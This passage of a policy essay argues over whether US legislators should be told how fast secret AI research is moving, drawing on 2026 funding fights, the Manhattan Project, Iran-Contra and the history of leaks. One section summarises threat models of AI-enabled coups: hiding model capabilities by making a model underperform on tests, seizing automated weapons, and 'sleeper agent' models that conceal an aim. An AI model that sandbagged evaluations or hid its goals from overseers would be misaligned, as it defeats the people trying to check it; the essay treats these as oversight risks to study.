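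It is hard to trace what Congress did with the $9 billion. The White House was already moving $800 million from other purposes to speed up computing purchases. The law lets intelligence agencies do this without a new vote if they notify the relevant committees, so some members probably heard about that money. The Senate Intelligence Committee passed its annual intelligence bill by 14 votes to 3 on 21 May (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026), the day before the *Times* published its story. The amounts in that bill are classified, so the public cannot tell whether it included money for the chips.

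On 24 June the White House requested extra money, mostly for the war with Iran, including $67.1 billion for the military. Of that, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs" and $5.1 billion for "Cybersecurity and Autonomy". Either line could have covered the chips, though no public document places them there. The larger line is less likely, because the budget director's letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Trump's budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech*, listed classified programmes among the costs of the Iran war. The Congressional Research Service found too little detail to tell whether the request duplicated money already in the 2027 budget. Several members of the House defence appropriations subcommittee reportedly asked for more detail at a closed hearing on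 1 July.

The vagueness also troubled Onebrief, a company that sells AI software and wanted the spending. Lackey (2026), who works there, complained in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the request had no dedicated money for the AI software that President Trump had ordered the government to adopt that same month.

In July the House passed a Pentagon funding bill and a budget blueprint meant to pay for the war (McDaniel 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). The blueprint then stalled in the Senate over an unrelated voting bill (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*). The unclassified text of the House Intelligence Committee's bill gives no amounts for its extra spending on advanced models (Federal News Network).

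In late November Congress was discussing a stopgap bill, which would by default exclude new programmes, so the White House sent a list of requested exceptions on 23 November. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, describes items for missiles, submarines and a new battleship, but none for AI chips, although more Pentagon requests were due. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argued that defence needs steady annual increases and that one-time infusions of cash would not be enough.

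No public record shows that Congress had approved or refused the $9 billion by early December, though it may have acted in a classified schedule. If it had not, the decision had been pending for more than six months. If METR's estimate is right, AI progressed about as much in that time as it would have in a year at the earlier pace. A legislator who knew the pace would at least have understood how much the delay mattered.

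### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the main American precedent for asking legislators to fund something they know nothing about. It had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. President Roosevelt paid for the early work partly from emergency funds. The Army then drew on broad headings in its wartime budget, such as "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". Most members of Congress who voted for those headings did not know they were funding a bomb.

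By early 1944 the sums needed for the atomic bomb were too large to get through Congress without its leaders' help. On 18 February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, met the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the chamber's majority and minority leaders. With him were General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime science. They described the weapon and warned that Germany might build one first. The three leaders agreed to get the money through without telling their colleagues what it was for. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators, including the leaders of both parties, so the two briefings reached seven of the 531 members of Congress.

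Harry Truman came close to discovering the atomic bomb project on his own while he was a senator. He chaired a committee that investigated waste in the war effort, and in June 1943 it was asking about a huge plant under construction at Hanford, in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned to say that the plant was part of a secret project he knew about personally. Truman replied, "That's all I need to know," and dropped the inquiry. When he tried again in 1944, Stimson turned him down. Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the bomb 13 days later.

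Secrecy helped the project move quickly and avoid argument. The Army could build several rival processes for making bomb material at once, expecting some to disappoint, and General Leslie Groves never had to defend the duplication at a public hearing. The project tested a bomb less than three years after he took charge. Secrecy did not stop Soviet spies from working inside the project, and it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from keeping legislators ignorant. The leaders Stimson briefed do not appear to have given the secret away.

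Secrecy meant that nobody in Congress could revisit the reason for spending on the atomic bomb. The House leaders had agreed to it because of a race with Germany. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet Congress voted another year's money in 1945 without any debate about what the weapon was now for. Officials also carried the political risk alone, which gave them a reason to want a visible result. James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism".

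The clearest case of legislators deciding without facts they needed is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from most American atomic information. When Congress passed it, legislators did not know that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share atomic work and to use the bomb against others only with each other's consent. Members of the new congressional committee on atomic energy learned of the agreement in 1947, and some were appalled that a foreign government had a say over American weapons. Brien McMahon, the senator who had sponsored the act, later told Churchill that it would not have passed if he had known about the agreement.

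The comparison between AI acceleration and the bomb is weakened by the fact that private investors pay for most AI research, while the Manhattan Project used public money, and that AI acceleration is public knowledge, unlike the existence of the bomb programme. A closer parallel to the Quebec agreement would be a private agreement between the White House and a developer, such as one on who may see a forecast or when the company will slow down, that legislators did not know about when they wrote an AI law.

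### The case against, and the replies

Voters elected the president too, and no senator or representative faces the whole country's voters. The president also commands the armed forces and can act within hours. If authorisation means a decision by someone whom voters chose, a president who knows about acceleration already provides it. In June 2026 Trump publicly ordered the government and its security agencies to adopt AI faster, so voters could judge the direction of his policy without seeing the classified details.

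Executive decisions do have a democratic basis, but the Constitution requires Congress's agreement for spending and legislation because it does not treat the president's agreement as enough. What the president knows does not help a legislator who has to cast her own vote. Voters also elected Congress, and in November 2026 they gave both chambers to the other party. Since Trump cannot run again, they cannot vote him out over anything they learn later.

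Delegation is a more serious difficulty, because members approve secret spending every year and few of them read the figures. The Senate Intelligence Committee puts the amounts in a classified schedule that has the legal force of public law. The appropriations committees receive the schedule, and any senator may ask to see it under the committee's rules. Hardly anyone regards these budgets as illegitimate, because members know they are leaving the details to colleagues. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that secrecy can be democratic if citizens openly decide what kinds of things officials may keep secret.

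Because the 535 members of Congress can delegate, they do not all need to know about AI acceleration before any of them can vote properly. But delegation depends on the delegates being informed, so it supports telling some members. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said in July that the committee has a "heightened responsibility" because the agencies work out of public view (House Intelligence Committee 2026). Its members evidently do not take their own access for granted, since their bill would also forbid the agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Congress has openly delegated oversight of spying to these committees. But it has not decided who should receive developers' forecasts, so members have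 not delegated that subject to anyone.

The record of 2026 is the best argument that telling legislators would achieve little. By early September they had read about the Hugging Face break-in and a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor. Twenty representatives had asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) found no committee preparing to hold one soon. The Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House six, and the election campaign would take up most of those before November. At the end of the month The New Indian Express reported that Congress would almost certainly not pass an AI law before the midterms. Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought it would lose the race with China, and learning that American progress was faster than he had thought might only have hardened that view. Even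 a well-informed chamber may fail to get its way. Members could follow the war with Iran in the newspapers, and the House voted three times to limit it, but the fighting continued.

This is strong evidence that a lack of information was not the main thing holding Congress back in 2026, so briefing legislators would probably improve laws only modestly. The argument from authorisation still holds, because it concerns whether legislators' choices, including the choice to do nothing, are really theirs. General warnings about dangerous AI are also a poor substitute for figures relevant to a particular vote. A member can read many stories about rogue agents and still not know whether a two-year phase-in is too slow, or whether requested chips will be out of date on delivery.

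Legislators can ask for such figures, but asking has become harder. Agencies need approval from the White House counsel's office before they agree to testify. Under Trump's November order on congressional requests, contractors must also withhold communications that the White House considers privileged or risk losing their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). From January a committee chair can respond with a subpoena, but she would first have to know what to demand and from whom.

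## Whether informed legislators can check misuse by the executive

Telling legislators about AI acceleration could help them vote better, and it might also help them stop officials from abusing what those officials know. If only one developer and the executive knew how fast the developer's private models were improving, they would have an advantage over everyone who might oppose them. Whether to worry about this depends on several predictions about AI, and on how effectively informed legislators have restrained presidents before.

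### How secret acceleration could concentrate power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. People who seize power have always needed helpers, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that limit.

In their account, a developer first automates its own research, and its models then improve so fast that a lead of a few months amounts to years of progress. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after full automation. Meanwhile fewer people can use the best models, because the company keeps them from the public for safety reasons and AI replaces many of the employees who worked with them. A chief executive, or officials who demand access on security grounds, could end up with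 skills in hacking, weapons design and political strategy that nobody else has.

Those few people could also hide how good the models are, for instance by instructing a model to do badly on tests. They might then take control of automated weapons, or weaken elections and courts by more familiar political means.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that anyone can test a released model but only the company can test one that it uses internally. In their worked example, AI raises the yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods from threefold to ninefold. A ninefold gain previously took two years, so the company now makes a year's progress in six months. They warn that governments would have little time to prepare, and that a company could gather power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions.

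Some evidence supports the early steps. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the speed-up in Apollo's example, although METR measured performance on well-defined tasks, not training efficiency. Access to the best models has already narrowed, since the NSA could use Mythos when the public could not. Researchers have also built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide an aim until they can act on it.

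Some evidence points the other way. METR's estimate and Anthropic's declaration are public, so outsiders know about this speed-up. Davidson and colleagues concede that more organisations have trained near-frontier models since 2020 and that catching up may be getting cheaper, though they expect rising costs and automation to outweigh these trends.

Only argument supports the later steps. Nobody has fully automated AI research or replaced an army with machines, and Davidson and colleagues say the danger requires AI far more capable than that of 2025. They don't say how many leaders would try to seize power.

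That uncertainty is a reason to decide early who gets told, because if evidence for the later steps appeared, the people holding it would have the least reason to share it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share information about capabilities with their own employees, executive officials, independent experts and legislators, including several from every major party. Apollo's summary names cleared company staff and relevant government agencies, which on its own would limit disclosure within government to the executive branch.

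*The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) is about the government's own use of AI in national security. Classification already hides many of its decisions there from the public, and AI makes them harder still to oversee because people can't easily see how a system reached its answer. Patel (2025), reviewing the book, thinks it amply proves this.

A classified briefing only gives legislators access to secret information. That may be enough for them to follow the pace of research, because anyone can understand that research is moving twice as fast. A legislator who suspected an agency of misusing a model would need more, including records of what the agency asked the model to do and staff who could interpret them.

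### Iran-Contra

The best American test of what happens when the executive tells no legislators began after Congress had used what it did know to restrict the executive. In spring 1984 senators discovered that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours in support of the Contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government. William Casey, the CIA's director, had mentioned the mines in a single sentence of a long briefing. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12, and in October Congress barred the intelligence agencies from spending money on the Contras' war.

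President Reagan's staff kept the Contras supplied anyway. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the staff of the National Security Council, arranged arms deliveries paid for by private donors and foreign governments. The president had a board for catching illegal intelligence work, but its lawyer advised that the ban did not cover North's office.

When press reports led the House Intelligence Committee to ask questions, Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, assured it in writing that his staff had obeyed the law. North gave committee members the same assurance in August 1986. The members had no documents to check it against and dropped the matter. North testified a year later that he had misled Congress.

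The administration was also secretly selling missiles to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. On 17 January 1986 Reagan signed a finding, the document in which a president authorises a covert action. In it he ordered Casey to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until he directed otherwise. A 1980 law allowed a president to skip prior notice if he informed the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". Reagan overruled George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, who had argued against the sales. North then sent some of the profits to the Contras.

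The order held for nine and a half months. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine, *Ash-Shiraa*, revealed that McFarlane had secretly visited Tehran. Its information apparently came from a faction inside Iran's government. Casey briefed the intelligence committees on 21 November, and four days later the attorney general announced that money from the sales had gone to the Contras.

Special committees of both chambers jointly investigated the Iran-Contra affair and reported in November 1987. The majority, including three Republican senators, blamed "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law" and held Reagan ultimately responsible. Eight Republicans dissented, including then-congressman Dick Cheney. They attributed the affair to mistakes of judgement and defended a president's constitutional power to delay notification. The Justice Department had gone further in December 1986, concluding that the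 word "timely" in the notification law left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

Congress changed its oversight of the CIA between 1987 and 1991 in response to the Iran-Contra affair, according to *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history of the CIA's dealings with Congress. In 1988 the Senate passed a bill requiring notification within 48 hours, but it died in the House. The 1991 act requires a written finding for every covert action and forbids presidents to approve one after the fact. It also bans covert action meant to influence American politics, public opinion or media, which would cover one of the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe.

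However, the 1991 act kept the phrase "in a timely fashion" and set no deadline. President George H. W. Bush said he expected to notify Congress within a few days, but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. The act also requires a finding to state whether outsiders will take a significant part, but contractors don't count as outsiders. That rule would not require a president who used a developer with a government contract to mention the company.

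Iran-Contra is one case, and historians know about it because the secret came out. If other presidents successfully hid operations from every legislator, those operations are missing from the record. Notifying legislators might not have stopped the missile sales, since Reagan had already ignored the objections of Shultz and Weinberger, two of his most senior cabinet secretaries. But legislators, unlike the two secretaries, could have held hearings and cut off money.

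The most useful lesson for AI acceleration comes from North's meeting with the House committee, whose members asked the right question and accepted a false answer. Legislators would be in much the same position if an official assured them that research was going at a normal pace and they could not also see the measurements and the developer's forecast.

### CAISSI staff and the White House

Executive-only disclosure relies on the president's officials to notice and correct one another's mistakes. The recent history of CAISI, now CAISSI, shows how quickly those officials can become less independent of one another.

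In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. The centre continued its tests but no longer published the results.

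In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

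The November account is vaguer. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports, citing two former officials, that CAISSI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. The story does not identify the office or who made the request. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI and neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement. Its statement described Trump's Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

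Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The centre has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Both sides could be right, though nobody has reported a case in which the White House changed a test result, and the account of the informal reporting rests on anonymous sources.

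Even if every finding is honest, legislators must now ask for results they could read before the centre stopped publishing. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Commerce Department has an inspector general, a watchdog with access to its files, but the White House does not. Moving the testers to the White House could therefore put some of their work beyond the reach of independent investigators.

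Fewer people also now oversee the offices involved. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross is leaving. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reports that Clayton will run the office until the Senate confirms a successor, in addition to his intelligence and AI duties. If the CAISSI officials still answer to the cyber office, he would receive their results, oversee the intelligence agencies that use the models, and coordinate the policy that the results are supposed to test. This internal check would then depend on Clayton finding fault with his own offices.

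### What weakens the legislators' check

Party loyalty seriously weakens legislators' ability to check the executive. A committee's chair comes from the majority party, which is often the president's, and the chair largely decides what the committee investigates. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) describes a recent example. Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained on 30 November that its Republican chairman had left the committee out of interviews with Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Himes said that the committee's regular intelligence briefings made it uniquely able to ask how Nvidia's best chips had reached China, but he could not get it into the interviews.

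The Democratic majorities that take over in January will remove this obstacle for now, but it would return whenever one party held both the White House and Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee gives the majority just one more seat than the minority, which only partly protects it.

Secrecy also weakens the check by reducing public pressure on the executive. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied congressional investigations of presidents from 1953 to 2006 and found that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered a president's public approval by about 2.5 percentage points. That pressure depends on publicity, and a member who learns something in a classified briefing is not allowed to tell voters or most colleagues. Members who knew of the secret surveillance and interrogation programmes after 2001 faced this problem.

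A congressional intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, and if the president objects, the full chamber can decide whether to publish it anyway. Neither chamber appears to have ever used this procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection. The House committee used it in 2018 to release a memo about the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but Trump supported the release.

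The third weakness is that notification gives legislators no veto. A president can brief the committees, hear their objections and proceed anyway. He can also say later that Congress knew, which makes it awkward for members who stayed quiet to complain.

### What a briefed legislator can still do

These limits leave a legislator with several ways to act on what she learns.

- She can object in private to the president or his officials. In 1983 the Reagan administration reportedly dropped a plan to overthrow the military ruler of Suriname after members of the intelligence committees objected. A private objection gives nothing away to an enemy, but a president who feels strongly can ignore it.
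- She can try to withhold money. Congress ended a covert operation in Angola this way in 1976 and stopped the CIA's funding of the Contras in 1984. With AI, it could refuse to pay for an agency's contract with a developer, or make payment conditional on regular reports about the pace of research. It can't cut the developer's own budget, just as it could not cut the private donations that kept the Contras supplied.
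- She can press for closed hearings, where a committee can question officials and company executives under oath and demand documents. This normally needs the chair or a majority of the committee.
- She can refer a matter to an inspector general, such as the one at the NSA or the Commerce Department. Any member can do this alone, though the inspector general decides whether to investigate.

A member of the minority can object privately or make a referral, but controlling funding and holding hearings require a majority. The check is therefore stronger when officials brief members of both parties and when the president's opponents control at least one chamber.

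### Courts, inspectors general and whistleblowers

A sceptic could accept the danger of executive misuse and still prefer other watchdogs. Judges and inspectors general do not run for re-election as party candidates, and whistleblowers often see misuse before outsiders do. A court can also order an official to stop, which a senator cannot do even after being briefed.

Courts have trouble checking what the executive keeps secret, because somebody has to bring a case. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, revealed that the Army was spying on politically active American civilians. People who believed they were targets sued, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court ruled that the programme's mere existence had not harmed them enough to give them a claim. By then the Army had promised to cut back the programme, after press coverage and Senate hearings led by Sam Ervin. Suing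 over a forecast of AI progress that an agency had kept secret would be even harder, since nobody could easily show harm.

Prosecutors had more success over Iran-Contra. An independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, charged 14 people and secured 11 convictions. Appeals courts then threw out those of North and his superior, John Poindexter, because the testimony they gave Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at their trials. Through its hearings, Congress informed the public of what had happened but made it harder to punish the people responsible. President Bush later pardoned six other defendants.

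Inspectors general have staff, time and access to files that few legislators can match. Congress created an independent inspector general for the CIA in 1989, partly because the agency's in-house inspector had handled Iran-Contra poorly. But presidents can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The CIA's director may also block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days.

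Whistleblowers depend on legislators too. According to Snider, intelligence whistleblowers have had procedures for reaching Congress since 1998. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint from the committees, which learned it existed because Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, told them. Trump dismissed Atkinson the next spring.

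Those procedures were written for people working in or for the intelligence agencies, so a researcher at an AI company may not qualify. Federal trade-secrets law protects anyone who reveals a company secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected crime. Very fast research is not a crime, so an employee worried only about acceleration would have less protection. Davidson and colleagues treat whistleblowing as a failsafe for when other kinds of openness fail, which seems about right.

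A board with the power to block the training of new AI models would be a stronger check than a briefing. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes such a board, made up of technical experts, for a hypothetical single US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The project would also have internal auditors and a channel for resolving safety disputes raised by staff. However, Congress would need to give the board legal authority, and no such government project exists.

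Inspectors general and whistleblowers are probably better than legislators at finding misuse, and courts are better at punishing it. But an inspector general who found that the White House was hiding a developer's forecast would need to tell someone outside the executive, and for the intelligence agencies the law says that this is the two intelligence committees.

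## How much legislators leak, compared with the executive

Officials who keep secrets from the intelligence committees usually justify it by saying that legislators leak. Oliver North gave that reason in 1987 for having misled Congress, and the Trump administration gave it in 2025 when it cut back what it shared about Iran. The claim matters for AI acceleration because a developer may stop giving the government its forecasts if it expects them to leak to the press. The claim is hard to test because investigators seldom learn who leaked. In several of the best-known congressional cases, investigators proved much less than officials alleged.

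### Leaks blamed on Congress

Legislators have leaked secrets. In 1844 President Tyler sent the Senate a secret treaty to annex Texas, and five days later the *New York Evening Post* printed it. The Senate summoned the editor, but before he could testify, Senator Benjamin Tappan of Ohio admitted leaking the treaty. The Senate censured him 38 to 7. In *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media*, Rottman, Noble and colleagues trace this case and seven later Senate investigations, the last in 1929, to the Senate's habit of debating treaties and nominations in secret.

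Tappan was the only senator in those eight cases to admit a leak, and most of the others ended without a culprit. In 1848 the Senate confined a reporter, John Nugent, for about a month over a leaked peace treaty with Mexico. He never named his source, who was probably the secretary of state, James Buchanan. In 1890 a Senate committee searched the press gallery for cracks through which reporters might eavesdrop. The Senate gave up the secret sessions in 1929.

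The modern argument starts with the Pike report. Otis Pike, a New York Democrat, chaired a House committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 not to publish the committee's report until the president had cleared it. Daniel Schorr, a CBS correspondent, got a copy and passed it to the *Village Voice*, which printed long extracts in February. The House ethics committee hired former FBI agents and questioned hundreds of people, but Schorr refused to name his source and nobody else identified one. The most likely source is someone on the committee or its staff, since they wrote the report. But Pike pointed out that the CIA had also received a copy to review.

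Senator Patrick Leahy's case is more certain but less serious. He was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee when the committee voted not to release its draft report on the Iran arms sales. In January 1987 NBC broadcast details from the draft. Leahy left the committee that month, and in July he admitted letting an NBC reporter read the draft. This broke the committee's confidence, but the draft was reportedly unclassified. Critics have also accused him of revealing on television in 1985 that the United States had intercepted Egyptian communications. No inquiry appears to have established that he did.

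In March 1995, Representative Robert Torricelli, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, publicly announced that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. The victims were an American innkeeper and a guerrilla commander married to an American lawyer. Fox News' *Congressional Leaks* reports that Torricelli nearly lost his committee seat. He said his information had come from outside the committee, and the House ethics committee did not punish him.

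Torricelli's source was an executive official, Richard Nuccio of the State Department, who later lost his security clearance. The CIA had failed to tell the intelligence committees what it knew about the colonel, and its director, John Deutch, dismissed two senior officers over the affair. Deutch also issued new guidelines in 1995, which Snider says were meant to alert the committees to signs of operational trouble in time. The Torricelli case is poor evidence that briefings lead to leaks, because the CIA had not briefed the committees as it should have.

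The strongest modern case against a legislator dates from 2002. On 19 June CNN reported the wording of two messages that the NSA had intercepted on 10 September 2001 and translated two days later. One said the match was about to begin, and the other said the next day was zero hour. The NSA's director had just described the messages to the House and Senate intelligence committees in a closed session about the 11 September attacks. Vice President Cheney complained, and the committees' chairmen asked for an investigation. The FBI questioned members and staff and asked them to take lie-detector tests, which most members refused.

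In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the investigators had concluded that Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, the committee's senior Republican in 2002, was the source. Shelby denied leaking classified information. The Justice Department did not prosecute him, and the Senate ethics committee dropped the matter in 2005. The timing and the investigators' reported conclusion make it probable that somebody in the room leaked, but no court has tested the evidence against Shelby.

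James Wolfe, a staff member, is the only person convicted in these modern cases. He had been the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security for nearly three decades, responsible for protecting the secrets that agencies sent it. The FBI began looking at him after an April 2017 press report about Russian spies' attempt to recruit a Trump campaign adviser. Wolfe pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, and a judge sentenced him to two months in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with disclosing classified information, though he admitted passing on non-public information about the committee's work.

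The most recent case had the largest effect on what Congress receives, although it has the least evidence of a congressional leak. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. Within days CNN reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, had preliminarily estimated that the strikes set Iran's programme back by only months. Administration officials suspected Congress because the leak came soon after the agency posted the assessment on a secure system that Congress uses. Axios reported that they decided to post less there.

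The only evidence officials made public against Congress was the timing of the leak. People in the Pentagon and other agencies also had the assessment, and some had their own reasons to dispute the president's account. The FBI opened an investigation, but no member or congressional aide appears to have faced charges.

President George W. Bush had reacted similarly in October 2001. After the *Washington Post* reported what intelligence officials had told legislators about the risk of further attacks, he restricted classified briefings to eight congressional leaders. Members of both parties protested, and he relaxed the order within about a week. Both presidents restricted access before establishing who had leaked, so Congress can lose information because of a leak that nobody has traced to it.

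A briefed member can also get into trouble without leaking anything. George Brown, a California Democrat, resigned from the House Intelligence Committee in 1987 after the Reagan administration criticised him for talking publicly about military satellites. As Fox News recounts, Brown replied that he had discussed the same subjects without any fuss before he joined the committee. The same could happen with AI acceleration, because much about it is public. Officials might accuse a senator of confirming a secret if she quoted METR's published estimate after a classified briefing.

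The small number of legislators convicted of leaking is weak evidence that few of them leak. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so only the Senate can punish a senator who reads a secret aloud in the chamber. After the Tappan affair, the Senate resolved that disclosing its confidential papers would be grounds for expulsion, but neither chamber has ever expelled a member for such a disclosure.

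### Leaks from the executive

Members of Congress from both parties have accused the executive of leaking more than they do. In late 1985, CIA Director William Casey publicly accused the Senate Intelligence Committee of compromising secrets. Senator Patrick Leahy replied that the administration was the source and that leaks had never been worse, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*.

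The committee's chairman, Dave Durenberger, was a Republican like Casey and President Reagan, which gives his answer more weight than Leahy's. *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (Engelberg, 1986) reports that Durenberger said in a speech that April that executive officials were largely to blame. He said they leaked to win arguments inside the government. His example was the debate over whether the United States could verify Soviet compliance with arms-control treaties. Two newspaper columnists, Rowland Evans and Robert Novak, had quoted a classified CIA report on the difficulties of verification, and Durenberger thought the disclosure clearly helped one side before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

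The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized* lists other examples Durenberger gave. Officials had disclosed a covert action against Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. The *Washington Times* had reported, based on leaks, that the United States had a "mole" in Nicaragua's government, and two weeks later Nicaragua arrested three minor officials and charged them with helping the CIA. Reagan had remarked that he favoured covert support for rebels in Angola. That last example was not strictly a leak, since a president may disclose secrets, but Durenberger argued that it taught subordinates to be careless.

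Durenberger and Casey then both argued their cases at a journalists' meeting in September 1986. Connell (1986) reports in *Durenberger Blames Reagan Administration for Some News Leaks* that the senator said Casey himself had left a White House briefing and revealed that Soviet pilots were flying reconnaissance aircraft in Nicaragua. Durenberger knew of no attempt to punish any of the officials he blamed for leaks. He complained that the administration often cut the committees off because of leaks they had nothing to do with. Casey wanted tougher laws against officials who leaked and news organisations that published the leaks.

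Durenberger had an interest in defending his committee, and officials could fairly object that he chose his own examples. The administration's disciplinary action gave his view some support. *Plugging the Torrent of Secrets*, a Los Angeles Times article by a member of one of the intelligence committees, mentions that the administration had identified two of its own political appointees as leakers, one at the State Department and one at the Pentagon, and dismissed them. In October, after a 16-month review of security done in cooperation with the administration, the Senate committee reported that official disclosures and leaks had become "so commonplace" that they endangered sensitive programmes (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

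Within about a year of blaming the executive, both of the committee's leaders had themselves disclosed something they should have kept secret. Leahy let the NBC reporter read the Iran draft a few months after the two senators led this counter-attack. In March 1987 Durenberger, who had by then left the chairmanship, told Jewish audiences in Florida that the United States had once recruited an Israeli officer as a spy. The Senate ethics committee later criticised him for it.

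In his televised testimony of July 1987, North said that members of Congress had damaged American intelligence by leaking details of how the United States intercepted the hijackers of the *Achille Lauro*. Palestinian gunmen had seized the Italian cruise ship in October 1985 and murdered an American passenger, and American fighter jets then forced down the Egyptian airliner carrying the hijackers away. North gave the leak as one reason for keeping Congress uninformed about Iran and the Contras. *Newsweek*, which had published a detailed account of the interception in 1985, responded by reporting that North himself had leaked those details to it.

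The episode shows that an official who was leaking could cite leaks as his reason for not telling Congress, and that members could not know he was leaking until a magazine broke its promise to keep a source confidential. It doesn't prove that no legislator talked about the interception.

The usual explanation for why the executive punishes so few of its own leakers is that investigators can rarely identify them and a trial may reveal more secrets than the original leak. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under President Obama. He accepts that the practical difficulties are real but argues, from interviews and records he requested from agencies, that senior officials tolerate leaks because leaks are useful to them.

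Pozen's central argument is that genuine leaks make "plants" believable. Plants are disclosures that an administration makes on purpose without putting its name to them. If every anonymous story came from the White House, readers and foreign governments would discount such stories as propaganda. A steady supply of genuine leaks leaves them unsure which stories are planted. Many disclosures fall between leaks and plants because nobody clearly authorised or forbade them, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". Tolerating leaks also placates people in Congress and the press who object to secrecy. Officials limit leaking through informal punishments, such as lost access, and seldom go to court.

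If Pozen is right, executive officials complain about congressional leaks partly because they can't control them. A plant or a "pleak" usually serves someone in the executive, while a legislator is more likely to leak to embarrass the president or stop a policy. Pozen's theory does not show that legislators leak less, since he studied the executive, and the burst of leak prosecutions under Obama suggests that official tolerance has limits. But his theory does imply that the small number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how many officials leak.

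### Counts of leaks, and what they miss

Several bodies have counted leaks. Each counted something different, and none of their totals gives a reliable comparison between Congress and the executive.

For *Data on Employees Affected by Federal Security Programs*, Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, asked agencies how many unauthorised disclosures they had recorded. Nine agencies reported 165 for 1985, including 113 that they had not reported to the Justice Department. The count includes only disclosures that the agencies noticed, and it does not show how many came from Congress and how many from the agencies.

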